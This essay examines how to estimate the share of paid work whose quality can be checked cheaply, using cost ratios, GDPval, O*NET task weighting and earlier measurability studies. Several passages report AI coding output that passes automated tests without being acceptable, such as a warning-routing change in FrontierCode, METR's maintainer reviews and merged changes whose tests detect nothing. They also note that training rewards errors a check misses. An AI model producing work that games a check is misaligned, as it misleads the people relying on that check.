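# What share of economically valuable work can be checked cheaply

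## Deciding what counts as cheap checking

Verification means judging whether a finished piece of work is good enough for its purpose. Most paid work is verified in some way. For example, a bookkeeper adds up a payroll run a second time, and an editor reads an article before it goes to print. The effort this takes, compared with the effort of the work itself, varies a great deal from task to task. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives sudoku as one example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve. By contrast, a demographer can forecast a country's 2060 population in an afternoon, but nobody can check the forecast for decades.

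People have long asked how much paid work lies near the sudoku end, where answers are easy to check. AI has made the question pressing, partly because of how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer lets a system attempt a task many times, scores every attempt, and adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This only works if each attempt can be scored. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes how software can supply the score in mathematics and programming, either by an exact match with a known answer or by unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and compare what it does with what it should do. Software of this kind doesn't exist for work such as writing a eulogy or planning a merger strategy.

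The question also matters to whoever pays for the work, because a buyer needs a reason to accept a result, and a low production cost isn't one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the spread of AI as a race between the falling cost of automating and the persistent cost of verifying. It notes that the first widely adopted AI products clustered in areas where a person can verify the output in seconds.

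No official statistic measures the share of economically valuable work that can be checked cheaply. Statistical agencies count workers, wages and output. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, includes ratings of each task's relevance, importance and frequency, but not the cost of judging the result. Research on AI and productivity has mostly left out this cost too. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, reviews the best-known controlled studies and concludes that they measure what a tool produces and that none measures what it costs to check. Anyone who wants an estimate of the share therefore has to construct one, starting with a definition of cheap checking.

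### A ratio and an error rate

Cheap checking means judging whether work is good enough, with a stated error rate, at a small fraction of the cost of doing it. A task is checkable if its output can be judged this way.

The definition must compare the time spent checking with the time spent doing the work, because absolute times mislead. Two hours spent checking a contract that took three weeks to draft is cheap, but two minutes spent checking an email that took three minutes to write is not. The definition must also include an error rate, because anyone can check anything quickly by checking it badly. A check can pass bad work (a false positive) or reject good work (a false negative), and the two mistakes seldom do equal harm.

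How small must the fraction be? There is no agreed figure, but for a given use one can work out where a check becomes too dear. Suppose a firm has an AI system attempt a task, pays someone to check the result, and pays a person to redo the task from scratch whenever the result fails. Using AI pays when

AI cost + checking cost + (failure rate × cost of redoing) < human cost.

Suppose the human cost is 100, the AI cost is 2 and the AI's failure rate is 40%. With a check that costs 15, the total is 2 + 15 + 40 = 57, and the firm saves 43. With a check that costs 60, the total is 2 + 60 + 40 = 102, and the firm loses 2 by using the AI. The firm breaks even when the check costs 58, which is the human cost minus the AI cost and the expected cost of redoing failed work.

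*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on office work, applied this calculation to 220 tasks that experienced professionals had drawn from their own jobs. The tasks took a person 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes, about 27% as long, to review an AI attempt. GPT-4o's work beat the human's 12.5% of the time, and using it slowed the job to 0.87 times the unaided speed once review and redoing were included. GPT-5's work won 39% of the time, and using it raised the speed to 1.12 times. If review and redoing are left out, GPT-5 appears 90 times faster than a person. Both models are now old, and a better one would reduce the redoing but would not by itself shorten the 109-minute review.

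Two features of the calculation deserve more suspicion than they usually get. First, Patwardhan and colleagues counted an AI attempt as a failure whenever the expert did not prefer it to the human's, which is a much stricter test than whether the work was good enough. When other experts re-examined the attempts on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker, and only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Second, the calculation leaves out the cost of reviewing the human's work, an omission that Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If the firm would have a supervisor review human work anyway, the example's expensive check of 60 belongs on both sides. The human route then costs 160 and the AI route costs 2 + 60 + 0.4 × 160 = 126, so the AI route becomes the cheaper one.

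Break-even is therefore a poor definition of cheapness for an estimate of the whole economy, although it is the right calculation for a firm. If the failure rate in the first example falls from 40% to 5%, the check costing 60 is worth paying for even with no review of human work, since 2 + 60 + 5 = 67, yet the checking itself has not changed. A share defined by break-even would grow whenever AI models improved, and a reader could not tell whether work had become easier to check or just less likely to be wrong.

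The calculation also assumes that the check never errs. Suppose the check costing 15 misses one failure in ten. Out of every 100 pieces of work, 36 now come back for redoing and 4 go out defective. The visible cost per piece is 2 + 15 + 36 = 53, so the less accurate check appears cheaper. The saving of 47 per piece disappears once a defective piece costs more than 1,175 to put right, nearly twelve times the price of the task. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this figure the break-even defect cost and recommends publishing it beside any claim of time saved, so that readers can compare it with their own stakes.

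Lijo also works out how long a sensible person would keep checking. In the model, someone looks for a possible defect, which takes κ minutes on average to find if it exists. A defect takes *R* minutes to repair if found and causes a loss of *c* minutes later if missed. The checker should stop once the chance that a defect is present and still unfound falls to κ/(*c* − *R*), because after that another minute of looking saves less than a minute on average. With κ at 5, *R* at 10 and *c* at 600, this threshold is 0.85%, and a draft with a one-in-ten chance of a defect is worth about 12 minutes of checking. If *c* is 60, as for a slide that only colleagues will see, the threshold rises to 10%, and the same draft is not worth checking at all. The formula assumes that the search finds defects at a steady rate, and Lijo reports that it breaks down under other assumptions. The right amount of checking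 still depends on the stakes, however, so nobody can say how long a piece of work takes to check until someone sets the acceptable error rate.

### From a program to a long wait

A program is the cheapest check to run. Payroll software compares totals in milliseconds, and a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of its language. But writing the check costs money. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI coding whose tasks come from the maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes go into the shared code. Each maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task, much of it on the checks. That is far too long for a single piece of work, but spread over 10,000 training attempts it comes to about 14 seconds each. Whether a program counts as a cheap check therefore depends on how often someone will run it, and a good deal of office work happens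 only once.

Programs also make mistakes, often by being too strict. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that the tests accompanying a change to open-source code check that particular change and were never meant as a standard for every possible solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) measures the problem. The study took AI-written fixes that had failed a widely used benchmark's tests, on tasks where its judges suspected an unreasonable requirement. It then loosened that requirement and reran the tests. Between 64% and 72% of the regraded fixes passed, depending on the instructions for loosening. Weaker tests pass more work in any case, so the study also loosened tests that the judges had not flagged, and 32% of those fixes passed. The gap between the two results is better evidence of over-strictness than the higher pass rate alone.

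Comparing work with a known answer costs little more, if a known answer exists. To get exact answers for a study of AI on financial documents, Ahuja used a script that picked the fees and dates first and then wrote a fund document around them. Even so, one answer key was wrong on a question of legal classification, so the scoring counted two models' correct answers as errors and gave full marks to a third model that made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic safeguard passed, and the error was discovered only because a result looked implausible.

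When a task has no single right answer, an expert can write a marking scheme, which AI researchers call a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual scoring method. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the work should contain and negative for something it should avoid, and an AI model decides whether each criterion holds. The score is the weight of the good points present and the bad points absent, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a legal memo might have criteria worth 5 (cites the governing statute), 3 (states the deadline) and −2 (invents a case). A memo that cites the statute, omits the deadline and invents nothing scores (5 + 2)/(5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, credits rubrics with extending reinforcement learning to work that has no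 automatic check. Rubrics do this by moving the expert's judgement earlier, to the choice of criteria. The score is only a proxy for quality, because a memo can meet every criterion and still miss what the client needed.

The next kind of check is an expert reading the work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the cost of this check as rising with depth. A first look catches the obvious errors, while deeper checking means recomputing results independently, cross-checking them against outside sources or consulting a specialist. At the greatest depth, the checker redoes the work, and the ratio of checking to doing reaches one.

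The last resort is to wait for the outcome. Waiting may take almost no labour, but money stays tied up and mistakes multiply in the meantime. The outcome may also say little about whether the decision was good, because good decisions can turn out badly by chance.

### Taste, trust and slow outcomes

Some work can't be checked cheaply because its quality is a matter of taste, and more effort doesn't change that. Two capable creative directors can study the same poster from a brand campaign for a week and still disagree. Longer study doesn't make their judgments more accurate, and it is unclear what would count as an error. Much office work is also partly a matter of taste. The GDPval experts, who weighed structure, style and aesthetics as well as correctness, agreed with one another 71% of the time.

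Therapy depends on trust. A supervisor could read a transcript and confirm that the therapist followed an accepted method. But part of what the client pays for is a particular person's attention and discretion, and a transcript contains little evidence of either. Clients mostly check the therapist instead of the work, relying on a licence, a recommendation and their own impressions.

A drug programme is hard to check because the results take so long. Chemists can confirm within days that a compound is pure, but a company needs years of trials to learn whether it helps patients, and rare harms may show up only after the drug is on sale. The eventual answer is objective and may be as firm as any in science, but it arrives too late to guide the thousands of decisions that led to it. Delay can also combine with differences in taste. People may disagree about whether a brand campaign is good,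 and the sales figures that settle part of the argument arrive a year later.

Economists have long sorted goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search goods, which a buyer can assess before purchase, from experience goods, which a buyer can assess only by using them. A desk is a search good and a restaurant meal is an experience good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers whether or not it was diseased, and never learns which it was.

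Paid work falls into the same classes. A balanced payroll run is close to a search good, new accounting software is an experience good, and legal advice is often a credence good, because a contract's flaws may not show unless it comes before a court. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-assisted knowledge work, where errors may stay hidden even after use unless an expert evaluates the work. Credence goods can still be judged, but Darby and Karni's point was that this takes additional, costly information. A pathologist could examine the removed appendix, for example. How a piece of work is classed therefore depends on who is checking it and how much they will spend, so the distinction comes back to a ratio of costs.

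### Checks for training and checks for acceptance

Nelson's classes concern buyers, whose needs differ from those of AI developers. Developers use training checks to score an AI system's attempts while it is learning. Employers, clients and users use acceptance checks to decide whether to use a finished piece of work. Much confusion about "verifiable" work comes from treating these two kinds of check as one.

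A training check has to run thousands of times, so each run must be very cheap, but it can use problems whose answers the developer already has. Ahuja's invented fund documents would work well for this. A bank that wants the fees from a real document has no answer key, since with one it wouldn't need the work done. The training check may also tolerate scattered mistakes, which tend to average out over many attempts. Errors that the check consistently misses are more dangerous, because training rewards them.

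An example from FrontierCode shows how work can pass one kind of check and fail the other. The task was to route all of a program's warning messages through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line of each multi-line warning through the function and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. A user would see exactly the same text, so the change would pass a test of behaviour, the usual training check for code. The project's maintainer would refuse the change because it is correct only if the function always writes to the error output. The next person to alter the function could split a warning in two.

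METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how often AI-written code passes automated tests but would be rejected by a project's maintainers. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, mixed with human-written ones, without knowing which came from AI. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had a single attempt with no feedback, so this result is weak evidence about current systems used well, but it does show that automated tests and maintainer review measure different things. Maintainer review is also imperfect, since the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, all of which the projects had already merged. METR adjusted its results to account for this.

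Acceptance can also be too lenient. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports on 30 changes by AI coding agents that were supposed to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured them, 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 brought no significant gain or made matters worse. Many came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have detected whether the change did anything. Speed is among the easiest properties of software to measure, yet the projects merged the changes without evidence that anyone had run this cheap check. This is a reason to be wary of inferring what people could check from what they check now.

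Physical work often shows the reverse mismatch, in that the result is easy to check but the task is hard for AI to practise. Anyone can see in a second whether a dish is clean, so washing up passes the acceptance test for cheap verification about as easily as any job. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that verifiability is the best single predictor of what AI will automate. He says that to practise a task, a system must be able to start afresh, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. A camera could provide the reward for a dishwashing robot, but somebody has to dirty the plates again, each attempt takes minutes rather than milliseconds, and some attempts break dishes. Simulation helps only to the extent that simulated grease behaves like real grease. An estimator who wants to know what a customer can accept at a glance will therefore rate washing up near the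 top, while one who wants to know what AI can learn will rate it low or leave it out.

Neither check covers whether the work was worth doing. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it was worth proving. A person also still has to read the formal statement to confirm that it expresses the intended claim. Similarly, software can confirm that the figures in a market report add up, but someone has to judge whether the firm needed the report. One salary usually covers both choosing the work and doing it, so an estimator who classifies mathematical research as "checkable" because proofs can be checked also counts the choice of problem as checkable.

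### What an estimator has to declare

Before rating any task, an estimator should state who does the checking, for what purpose, at what error rate and with which tools. Each choice can change whether a task counts as cheap to check.

The amount of work checking takes depends on who does it and how many people repeat it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that a scientific paper's author sets out an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. If a check takes a tenth as much work as writing the paper and twenty readers each do one, checking takes twice as much work as writing. If all twenty trusted a single reviewer to do the check, it would take only a tenth as much.

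A check can be for training or for acceptance, and the purpose of an acceptance check determines the bar, including the tolerated error rate. Ahuja tested 72 combinations of AI model, instructions and document task against two bars. The bar for a demonstration was one entirely correct run on one case, and 57 combinations met it. For use in a regulated firm, Ahuja required 99% accuracy over all cases and repeats, the same output each time, citations that occur in the source, and stated confidence that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Only 32 combinations met all these requirements. These bars are one practitioner's view of what regulated work demands, and Ahuja publishes them so that others can dispute them. An estimator who writes only "an expert could confirm that this is right" doesn't specify which of the two bars they mean.

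The choice of which tools to assume is the hardest to state honestly. *Redrawing the AI Map* allows that some work may be hard to verify only because nobody has yet invested in ways to evaluate it, in which case verification should get easier as those ways improve. Contract review may be an example, since software that linked every clause of a summary to its source would considerably shorten a lawyer's reading. Better tools are less likely to speed up drug trials, because much of the delay is the time a disease takes to run its course. Two estimators who agree on every fact about contract review today could still classify it differently if one assumes the tools lawyers have now and the other assumes the tools they may have in five years.

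## Choosing the tasks and the weights

After defining cheap checking, an estimator needs a list of work to apply the definition to, and most use the O\*NET database. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's effects on work and found that 16 used O\*NET. Those 16 studies share any errors or omissions in O\*NET, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks.

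### How O\*NET describes a job

O\*NET divides paid work in the United States into roughly 900 occupations and lists about twenty tasks for each, on average. A task is usually a single sentence, and O\*NET's *Task Statements* file ties each one to exactly one occupation. An identically worded task about involving parent volunteers in children's play therefore appears twice, once for kindergarten teachers and once for elementary school teachers.

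O\*NET also links tasks to broader work activities so that occupations can be compared. It lists 41 general activities, 332 intermediate ones and about 2,100 detailed ones. Rating activities instead of tasks takes much less work but is less accurate. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of how far language models could speed up work, gives the example of the detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions". It covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks for patrons and an online merchant who emails customers to confirm a shipment. A supervisor checks the cashier's work by counting the drawer at the end of the shift, while a program can confirm that the merchant's email was sent. An estimator who rated only the activity would have to give both tasks the same score.

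Most of the information about tasks comes from people who do the job. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement B* describes a survey that samples workplaces and then employees within them. For small, new or hard-to-locate occupations, O\*NET asks occupation experts. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) defines an expert as someone with at least a year in the occupation, five years' experience of it as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and some contact with it in the past six months.

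Respondents report whether a task is part of their job, how important it is on a scale of 1 to 5, and how often they do it, on a seven-point scale from once a year or less to hourly or more. A task's relevance is the share of respondents who do it. O\*NET classifies a task as core if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3, and as supplemental otherwise.

### Why the totals differ

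Studies that claim to cover the whole O\*NET database report 17,951 tasks, 19,265 tasks or 23,850 task-activity pairs. The counts differ partly because O\*NET is revised. It had 19,695 task statements in release 24.0, 18,796 in several recent releases, and 18,838 in release 31.0. Eloundou and colleagues used release 27.2, which had 19,265.

The figure of 17,951 comes from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), the paper behind the RL Feasibility Index. It counts tasks in 894 occupations from O\*NET release 30.0. O\*NET then published task ratings for the same number of occupations, and an index that weights tasks by importance can't use an occupation without ratings. Missing ratings probably account for most of the missing tasks.

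The largest total, 23,850, counts the rows in O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* file, each of which pairs a task with a detailed work activity. A task can appear in more than one row. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, rate each row separately because many task statements combine different kinds of work. Their example is diagnosing and repairing heating systems, where the diagnosis is reasoning and the repair is manual.

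The split also matters for checking. A householder can tell within an hour whether the heating works but, much like Darby and Karni's appendix patient, cannot tell whether the technician replaced a part that was sound. A single rating for the whole task would hide this difference. However, splitting a task into two rows makes it count twice in any estimate that gives every row the same weight.

### What a task statement omits

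One task listed for farm labor contractors, who supply crews to growers, is "Pay wages of contracted farm laborers". How easy it is to check depends on whether it includes getting the timesheets right, which the task description doesn't specify. Anyone with the timesheets and the agreed rates can recompute each payment, but that wouldn't catch hours that a foreman had invented.

The same contractors have the task "Recruit and hire agricultural workers". If success means filling forty places by Monday, the contractor can check it that day by counting the workers, but if it means finding workers who stay through the harvest, nobody will know for months. The grower, the contractor and a labour inspector would also judge the same crew by different standards.

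A task for some college teachers is "Initiate, facilitate, and moderate classroom discussions". An observer could count how many students spoke. To judge whether the discussion taught them anything, the observer would have to wait for an end-of-term exam, or for the students' later working lives, and even then two experienced teachers might disagree.

None of the three statements specifies a standard of quality, a judge or the time until the outcome is known. Raters have to fill these in, and two raters who do so differently are in effect rating different tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tell their raters to take the occupation's title into account, so that drafting correspondence is routine for a legal secretary and high-stakes for a chief executive. Raters can get some idea of the stakes from the title, but they still have to guess who will judge the correspondence and when.

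### Turning ratings into a share

Once every task has a rating, the share is a weighted average. Let *c* be 1 if a task is checkable and 0 if it isn't. Then

share = Σ (occupation's weight × Σ (task's weight within the occupation × *c*)) ÷ Σ occupation's weight,

where the task weights within each occupation add up to 1. The estimator chooses both sets of weights, and the choice can matter as much as the ratings.

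A hypothetical economy has 80 payroll clerks who earn $50,000 each and 20 executives who earn $400,000 each. The clerks have four tasks, three of them checkable. The executives have five, one of them checkable. Everyone divides their time equally among their tasks.

| Weight | Clerks' checkable work | Executives' checkable work | All work | Checkable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 3 | 1 | 9 | 44% |
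| Headcount | 60 workers' time | 4 workers' time | 100 workers' time | 64% |
| Wages | $3.0 million | $1.6 million | $12.0 million | 38% |

All three shares are correct. Counting tasks requires no data beyond the list itself, and anyone can reproduce the result. But the count depends on how finely O\*NET's analysts divided each job, and it gives an occupation with 500 workers as much weight as one with 5 million. Weighting by headcount suits someone who wants to know how many people's working time is at stake, although full-time equivalents are better where many people work part-time. Weighting by wages comes closest to measuring economic value. An employer who pays $400,000 for a year of someone's work presumably expects at least that much in return, so an hour of that work should count for more than an hour paid at $50,000 a year.

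The weights within an occupation also matter. Suppose the clerks' one uncheckable task, settling disputes about pay, takes half of their time instead of a quarter. The headcount share then drops from 64% to 44% and the wage share from 38% to 30%, although no task's rating has changed.

Researchers have mostly avoided estimating time. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. They also tried weighting by O\*NET's importance ratings, which did not significantly change their findings. They concede, though, that ignoring importance produces odd results, such as a fairly high exposure score for barbers. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight by importance throughout.

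The argument for weighting tasks by importance is that some brief tasks are the reason the job exists. An airline pilot spends far longer monitoring instruments than landing, so weighting by time would give landing too little weight. But importance ratings are crude. Every core task averages between 3 and 5, so one core task can never outweigh another by more than 5 to 3. The ratings also don't measure time, so a task rated very important might take up the morning or five minutes a year.

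### Estimating time from frequency

O\*NET does record how often people do each task, which bears on how much time they spend on it. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses these frequencies to estimate each task's share of a job. It converts the seven frequency steps into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 occurrences a year, where 260 stands for daily and 2,080 for every working hour. It then averages these over everyone in the occupation, counting people who never do the task as zero. If 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half about twice a week, the average is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. The task's share is this average divided by the sum of the averages for all the occupation's tasks.

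For farm labor contractors, the method assigns 24% of the job to supervising workers, 17% to paying wages and 13% to recruiting. Some of the figures are imprecise. For example, the estimate that contractors pay wages 343 times a year has a standard error of 168.

The larger difficulty is that O\*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so Bouquet and Sheffi assume that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes the same time. To test this, they doubled the duration of all non-routine tasks, and the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they made non-routine tasks take five times as long, the original shares explained 56%. They consider the measure robust because, they argue, durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, while frequencies differ by up to 2,080 to one.

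That defence is weaker for an estimate of checkable work. Suppose an executive approves expense claims for five minutes every working day and settles the annual budget once a year, which takes 100 hours. The claims make up 260 of the 261 occurrences, or more than 99%, but only about 22 of the 122 hours, or 18%. Rare tasks that take weeks, such as a budget or a merger, are often the hardest to judge for quality, while frequent short tasks tend to have records to check against. If that pattern is general, estimating time shares from frequency overstates how much work is checkable.

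Even so, the reconstruction shows how much weighting can matter with real data. Bouquet and Sheffi combined their time shares with census data on employment and pay, dividing each occupation's wages among its tasks in proportion to time. They then applied Eloundou and colleagues' exposure categories. Software built on a language model could at least halve the time needed for tasks that make up about 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment. Tasks with no exposure make up 34% of the wage bill and 43% of employment. Both calculations use the same ratings, so the differences come entirely from weighting by wages instead of employment.

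Exposure and checkability are different properties, so weighting by wages may move their shares in different directions. Exposed tasks are concentrated in well-paid jobs, so weighting by wages raises their share. In the toy economy, badly paid clerks do most of the checkable work, so weighting by wages lowers its share. Whether it raises or lowers the checkable share in the United States is an empirical question, which readers can't answer if an estimator reports only one weighting.

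Bouquet and Sheffi also found that weights based on importance, relevance or core status can't stand in for time shares. When tasks are weighted by time share, people whose jobs concentrate on a few tasks earn more, by about 6% for each standard deviation of concentration, after allowing for education, industry and how routine the work is. With the other three weights, the link is negative or indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence that the weights measure different things, but it doesn't establish that the time shares are accurate.

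The top 5% of tasks, 425 of them, account for 51% of the wage bill in the sample. An estimator who could collect only a few hundred careful ratings, with experts in each job supplying the missing standard and judge, could therefore cover half of the wages by rating those tasks.

Weighting by time shortens the list of tasks, because it requires frequency data. Usable frequency data exist for about 12,500 tasks, and 8,491 of these remained after quality checks and matching to census occupations. They cover the equivalent of 84 million full-time workers out of 128 million.

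### Where wages mislead

Dividing an occupation's pay among its tasks in proportion to time treats every hour of a person's work as equally valuable. Suppose that the toy economy's executives would earn $100,000 for ordinary management, and that firms pay them the other $300,000 for their skill at an uncheckable task, deciding which products to make. Their one checkable task then accounts for $20,000 of each executive's pay instead of $80,000, and the checkable share of all wages falls from 38% to 28%.

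Even this correction may not go far enough, because one person's judgement can determine what other people's work is worth. Suppose a manager who earns $260,000 a year spends two weeks deciding which product the company should build, and twenty engineers on $150,000 each then spend two years building it. The decision costs $10,000 in wages and the engineering costs $6 million. If automated tests can check all of the engineering, a wage-weighted estimate puts the checkable share of the project at 99.8%. But if customers don't want the product, the $6 million is wasted even if the code passes every test. Wages measure what the company paid for the work, so the decision gets only 0.2% of the weight even though the value of the code depends on it.

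Wages also reflect bargaining power, licensing rules and the scarcity of people willing to do a job. If a hospital finds a way to pay its nurses less, their work doesn't become less valuable. Wages are still the usual measure of value because they are available for every occupation and are in dollars, and no other measure has both advantages.

### Work outside the database

The calculation leaves out some work that creates value. New tasks are added late because O\*NET updates only some occupations each year. Its *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page lists updates from workers and experts for 78 to 101 occupations a year since 2022, and at that rate a full round takes about a decade. Work that has grown quickly, such as reviewing drafts written by AI, may be missing from the task lists for many occupations that now involve it. Other work is hard to list. Eloundou and colleagues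 warn that a task list may omit skills that a job tacitly requires, and that their results would largely fail if occupations don't break down into tasks.

Unpaid work is also missing. O\*NET surveys people in jobs, and weighting tasks by wages would value a parent's care for a child at zero anyway. Bouquet and Sheffi also leave out the self-employed, and the official pay data that Eloundou and colleagues used mainly cover documented employees in the formal economy.

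A share based on wages also leaves out income that goes to the owners of capital. If the toy economy's firms use payroll software for the clerks' three checkable tasks, the clerks' wage bill falls from $4 million to $1 million. Only $1.6 million of the remaining $9 million in wages pays for checkable work, so the checkable share drops from 38% to 18%. The payroll still goes out every month and is no harder to check than before. If cheaply checked work is automated first, as Karpathy expects, the wage-based share will keep shrinking as more of that work is automated. The share counts only checkable work that people are still paid to do, so it understates how much of the economy's output is checkable.

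All of this describes the United States. A country where most people farm or trade informally has a different mix of jobs, and even the same job, such as payroll clerk, involves different work where employers pay in cash and keep few records. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite an estimate by Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) that generative AI could automate the work of 5.5% of workers in high-income countries but only 0.4% in low-income ones. The estimate measures exposure, but it gives some idea of how inaccurate American weights might be in poorer countries.

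### What O\*NET's own review recommends

In a June 2026 review for the centre that maintains O\*NET, Putka and colleagues criticise how researchers have used the database, mainly because most studies equate a job with its tasks. Research on job performance also covers contextual performance, meaning behaviour outside the listed duties that keeps an organisation working, such as helping a colleague who has fallen behind. Putka and colleagues expect AI to affect this behaviour less than it affects tasks, so they think existing studies may overstate how much AI can change a job. Estimates of the share of checkable work that are based on task lists are probably too high as well, because a manager can seldom check helpfulness as easily as a payroll.

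The review recommends that O\*NET consider publishing 16 indices of its own. Four would cover the knowledge and skills a job requires, four the performance of tasks, four contextual performance and four the job as a whole. The performance indices would separate automation, in which AI acts without human approval, from augmentation, in which it assists a person who stays responsible. Several language models would supply the ratings, and the spread between their ratings would indicate how uncertain each one is. The review also favours some use of job advertisements, which are more current than O\*NET's surveys, if O\*NET first screens out advertisements that describe the job poorly.

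The indices would give estimators official ratings that O\*NET could update far more often than its surveys. But they would measure what AI can know, do or help with, so estimators would still have to add a rating for the cost of checking the result.

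## Rating the tasks

After listing and weighting the tasks, an estimator has to rate how easily each one can be checked. Economists, consultants and a data vendor have published relevant ratings or estimates, but for other purposes, such as predicting which jobs AI will learn or which tasks a firm can safely hand over. Each figure therefore mixes ease of checking with something else, and most leave out a large part of the economy.

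### Measurability before language models

The earliest ratings come from Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), who asked in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations* which tasks suit machine learning, in which a program improves at a task through experience. One of their criteria is that people can measure a task's actions and results well enough for a machine to learn which actions lead to which results. They mention a Google DeepMind system that its developers say cut the cost of cooling a data centre by 40% compared with the human engineers' settings. Cooling suits such a system because a meter can record the energy used after every adjustment.

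Crowd workers, who may not have known the job, rated O\*NET's roughly 2,000 detailed activities instead of its individual tasks. For each activity, they responded to 23 statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some statements are about clear goals and clear feedback, which come close to checkability, but others are about things like physical activity. The researchers combined the answers into one suitability score per activity, then used those scores to rate the tasks and occupations that include the activities.

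The scores are close together, with an average of 3.47 and half of all tasks between 3.25 and 3.68. Among occupations, concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.9, and massage therapists lowest, at 2.78. Brynjolfsson and colleagues published only overall scores, and we can't infer from those how much work has clear goals and feedback. If the statements count equally, a task with the lowest possible rating on feedback and the highest on the other 22 statements would average 4.83, which is above the highest score any activity received (4.48).

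In a later talk, *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, Brynjolfsson (2020) divided each occupation's wages among its tasks and added up the wages for tasks with a suitability score above the 90th percentile and a measurability rating above 4. These tasks accounted for $713 billion a year. Total US wages were then a little under $8 trillion, so these tasks made up about 9% of wages.

The 9% figure is a poor measure of how much work is measurable, because the method counts only tasks above the 90th percentile, and at most a tenth of tasks can be. Even if every task in the economy were perfectly measurable, the method would return roughly a tenth of wages, unless the most suitable tasks were unusually well or badly paid. The ratings also rest on fairly little data, since each activity's score comes from ten people's answers.

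In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the most measurable tasks tend to suit machine learning best, so as machines take them over, the remaining workers' performance becomes harder to evaluate. These workers bear more risk if their pay depends on results, because luck and noise account for more of what an employer can observe. Employers may have to pay them extra for that risk, in which case automation would also shrink the checkable share of wages by raising pay for the work that remains.

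### Easy and hard to learn

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Acemoglu divided tasks by how easily AI can learn them so that he could forecast productivity. Early experiments with AI had mostly used tasks that are easy to learn, and he wanted to know how much of the economy consists of similar tasks.

A task is easy to learn if it has an observable outcome and a fairly simple rule connects the worker's actions to that outcome, as in explaining how to boil an egg. A hard-to-learn task, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, depends on many details of the case and has no objective measure of success from which a system could learn.

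Acemoglu sorted the tasks in four steps. He used the verbs in O\*NET's task statements, then the work activities the tasks belong to, then clusters of words, and finally a classifier, a program that learned to label tasks from 500 examples people had labelled by hand. By this method, easy-to-learn tasks account for 72.6% of the wages paid for tasks exposed to AI.

That figure is a share of exposed tasks, not of all work. Exposed tasks make up about 20% of the wage bill in Acemoglu's calculation, so tasks that are both exposed and easy to learn account for 0.726 × 20%, or about 14.5%, of all wages. Acemoglu did not rate the work behind the other 80% of wages, because he did not need to for a forecast of AI's effects. The easy-to-learn share of all wages could therefore be anywhere from 14.5%, if none of the unrated work is easy to learn, to 94.5%, if all of it is.

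The 20% is open to dispute. In Bouquet and Sheffi's reconstruction, tasks with at least some exposure make up 66% of the wage bill. If 72.6% of those wages also went to easy-to-learn tasks, the result would be 48% instead of 14.5%. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion in the larger set, but the comparison shows how much the result depends on which tasks count as exposed, a decision unrelated to checking.

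Even within the exposed fifth, a task can be easy to learn without being easy to check, or the reverse. Finding a mathematical proof that a proof assistant will accept is an example of the reverse. Checking the result takes almost no effort, since the program either accepts the proof or rejects it, but no simple rule leads to a proof. The task therefore fails Acemoglu's second condition and counts as hard. Because an easy task must meet both conditions, the easy share leaves out checkable work of this sort.

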